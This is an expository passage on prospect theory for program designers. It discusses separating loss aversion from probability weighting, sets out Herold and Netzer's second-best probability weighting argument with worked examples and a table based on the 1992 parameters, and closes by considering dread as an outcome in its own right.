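A designer can keep the reference point and loss aversion but use the true probabilities. The argument is that a loss may really feel worse than an equal gain feels good, and only the person can say how much worse, but someone who acts as if a 1% probability were 4% seems to have made a mistake about a fact. If the distortions partly reflect the difficulty of combining numbers, as Oprea argues, a program without that difficulty has little reason to copy them.

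The split also simplifies the computation. With a fixed reference point, the program needs only the running total in its state, never has to randomize its choices, and has no reason to change its plan partway through.

Herold and Netzer (2023), in *Second-best probability weighting*, argue against removing one distortion at a time. They suppose that evolution favors people who accept a gamble exactly when its average payoff is positive, but that people already have an S-shaped utility function. They then ask which probability weights would lead to the best decisions.

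A gamble with a 10% chance of winning 100 and a 90% chance of losing 10 gains 1 on average. For a person with square-root utility and no loss aversion, the gain contributes $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and the loss subtracts $0.9 \times 3.16 = 2.85$, so they refuse. If they treat the 10% as 25% and the 90% as 75%, the gain contributes 2.5 and the loss subtracts 2.37, so they accept. In gambles that are close to fair, an unlikely gain has to be large, and overweighting its small probability compensates for the way square-root utility undervalues large amounts.

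With one possible gain, one possible loss and power-function utility, the right probability weights can correct every decision. They must turn the person's odds of winning, $q = p/(1-p)$, into $\lambda q^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the exponent and $\lambda$ the loss factor. To offset loss aversion, the person therefore needs extra optimism and should overweight a gain even when it is as likely as the loss. With more outcomes, Herold and Netzer find numerically that weighting of the familiar shape is still the best within the family they searched, but no longer corrects every decision.

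The 1992 parameters show how the split treatment can go wrong. The table gives the smallest prize at which a person would accept the first gamble and the largest loss they would accept in the second.

| Gamble | Break-even on average | Full 1992 parameters | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a prize, otherwise lose 1 | 19 | 20.9 | 71.3 |
| 5% chance of a loss, otherwise gain 1 | 19 | 3.7 | 11.3 |

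For the rare prize, overweighting almost exactly offsets loss aversion and the curved utility function, so removing the weights makes the person far too cautious by the standard of average payoffs. For the rare loss, the distortions push in the same direction, so removing the weights brings the person closer to the average. A split treatment could therefore improve a program that manages accident risks but make a program that looks for rare successes, such as drug discovery, much worse.

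Herold and Netzer's argument applies only if average payoff is the right standard. If a person really minds losing 1 more than twice as much as they enjoy gaining 1, they have good reason to demand a prize of 71, and the usual overweighting leads them to accept gambles that are bad for them. If loss aversion is a bias, the designer should remove it too, as Bleichrodt and colleagues do. Correcting the probability weights but keeping loss aversion is right only for someone whose loss aversion is a considered preference and whose probability weights are a mistake.

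People may also endorse their weights. A patient who refuses a 1% risk of paralysis may be counting the dread of living with that risk, which harms them even if paralysis never happens. The designer could then add dread to the utility function as a separate outcome and keep the true probabilities. But the designer can't tell from choices alone whether someone dreads the risk or misjudges it, and would have to ask.
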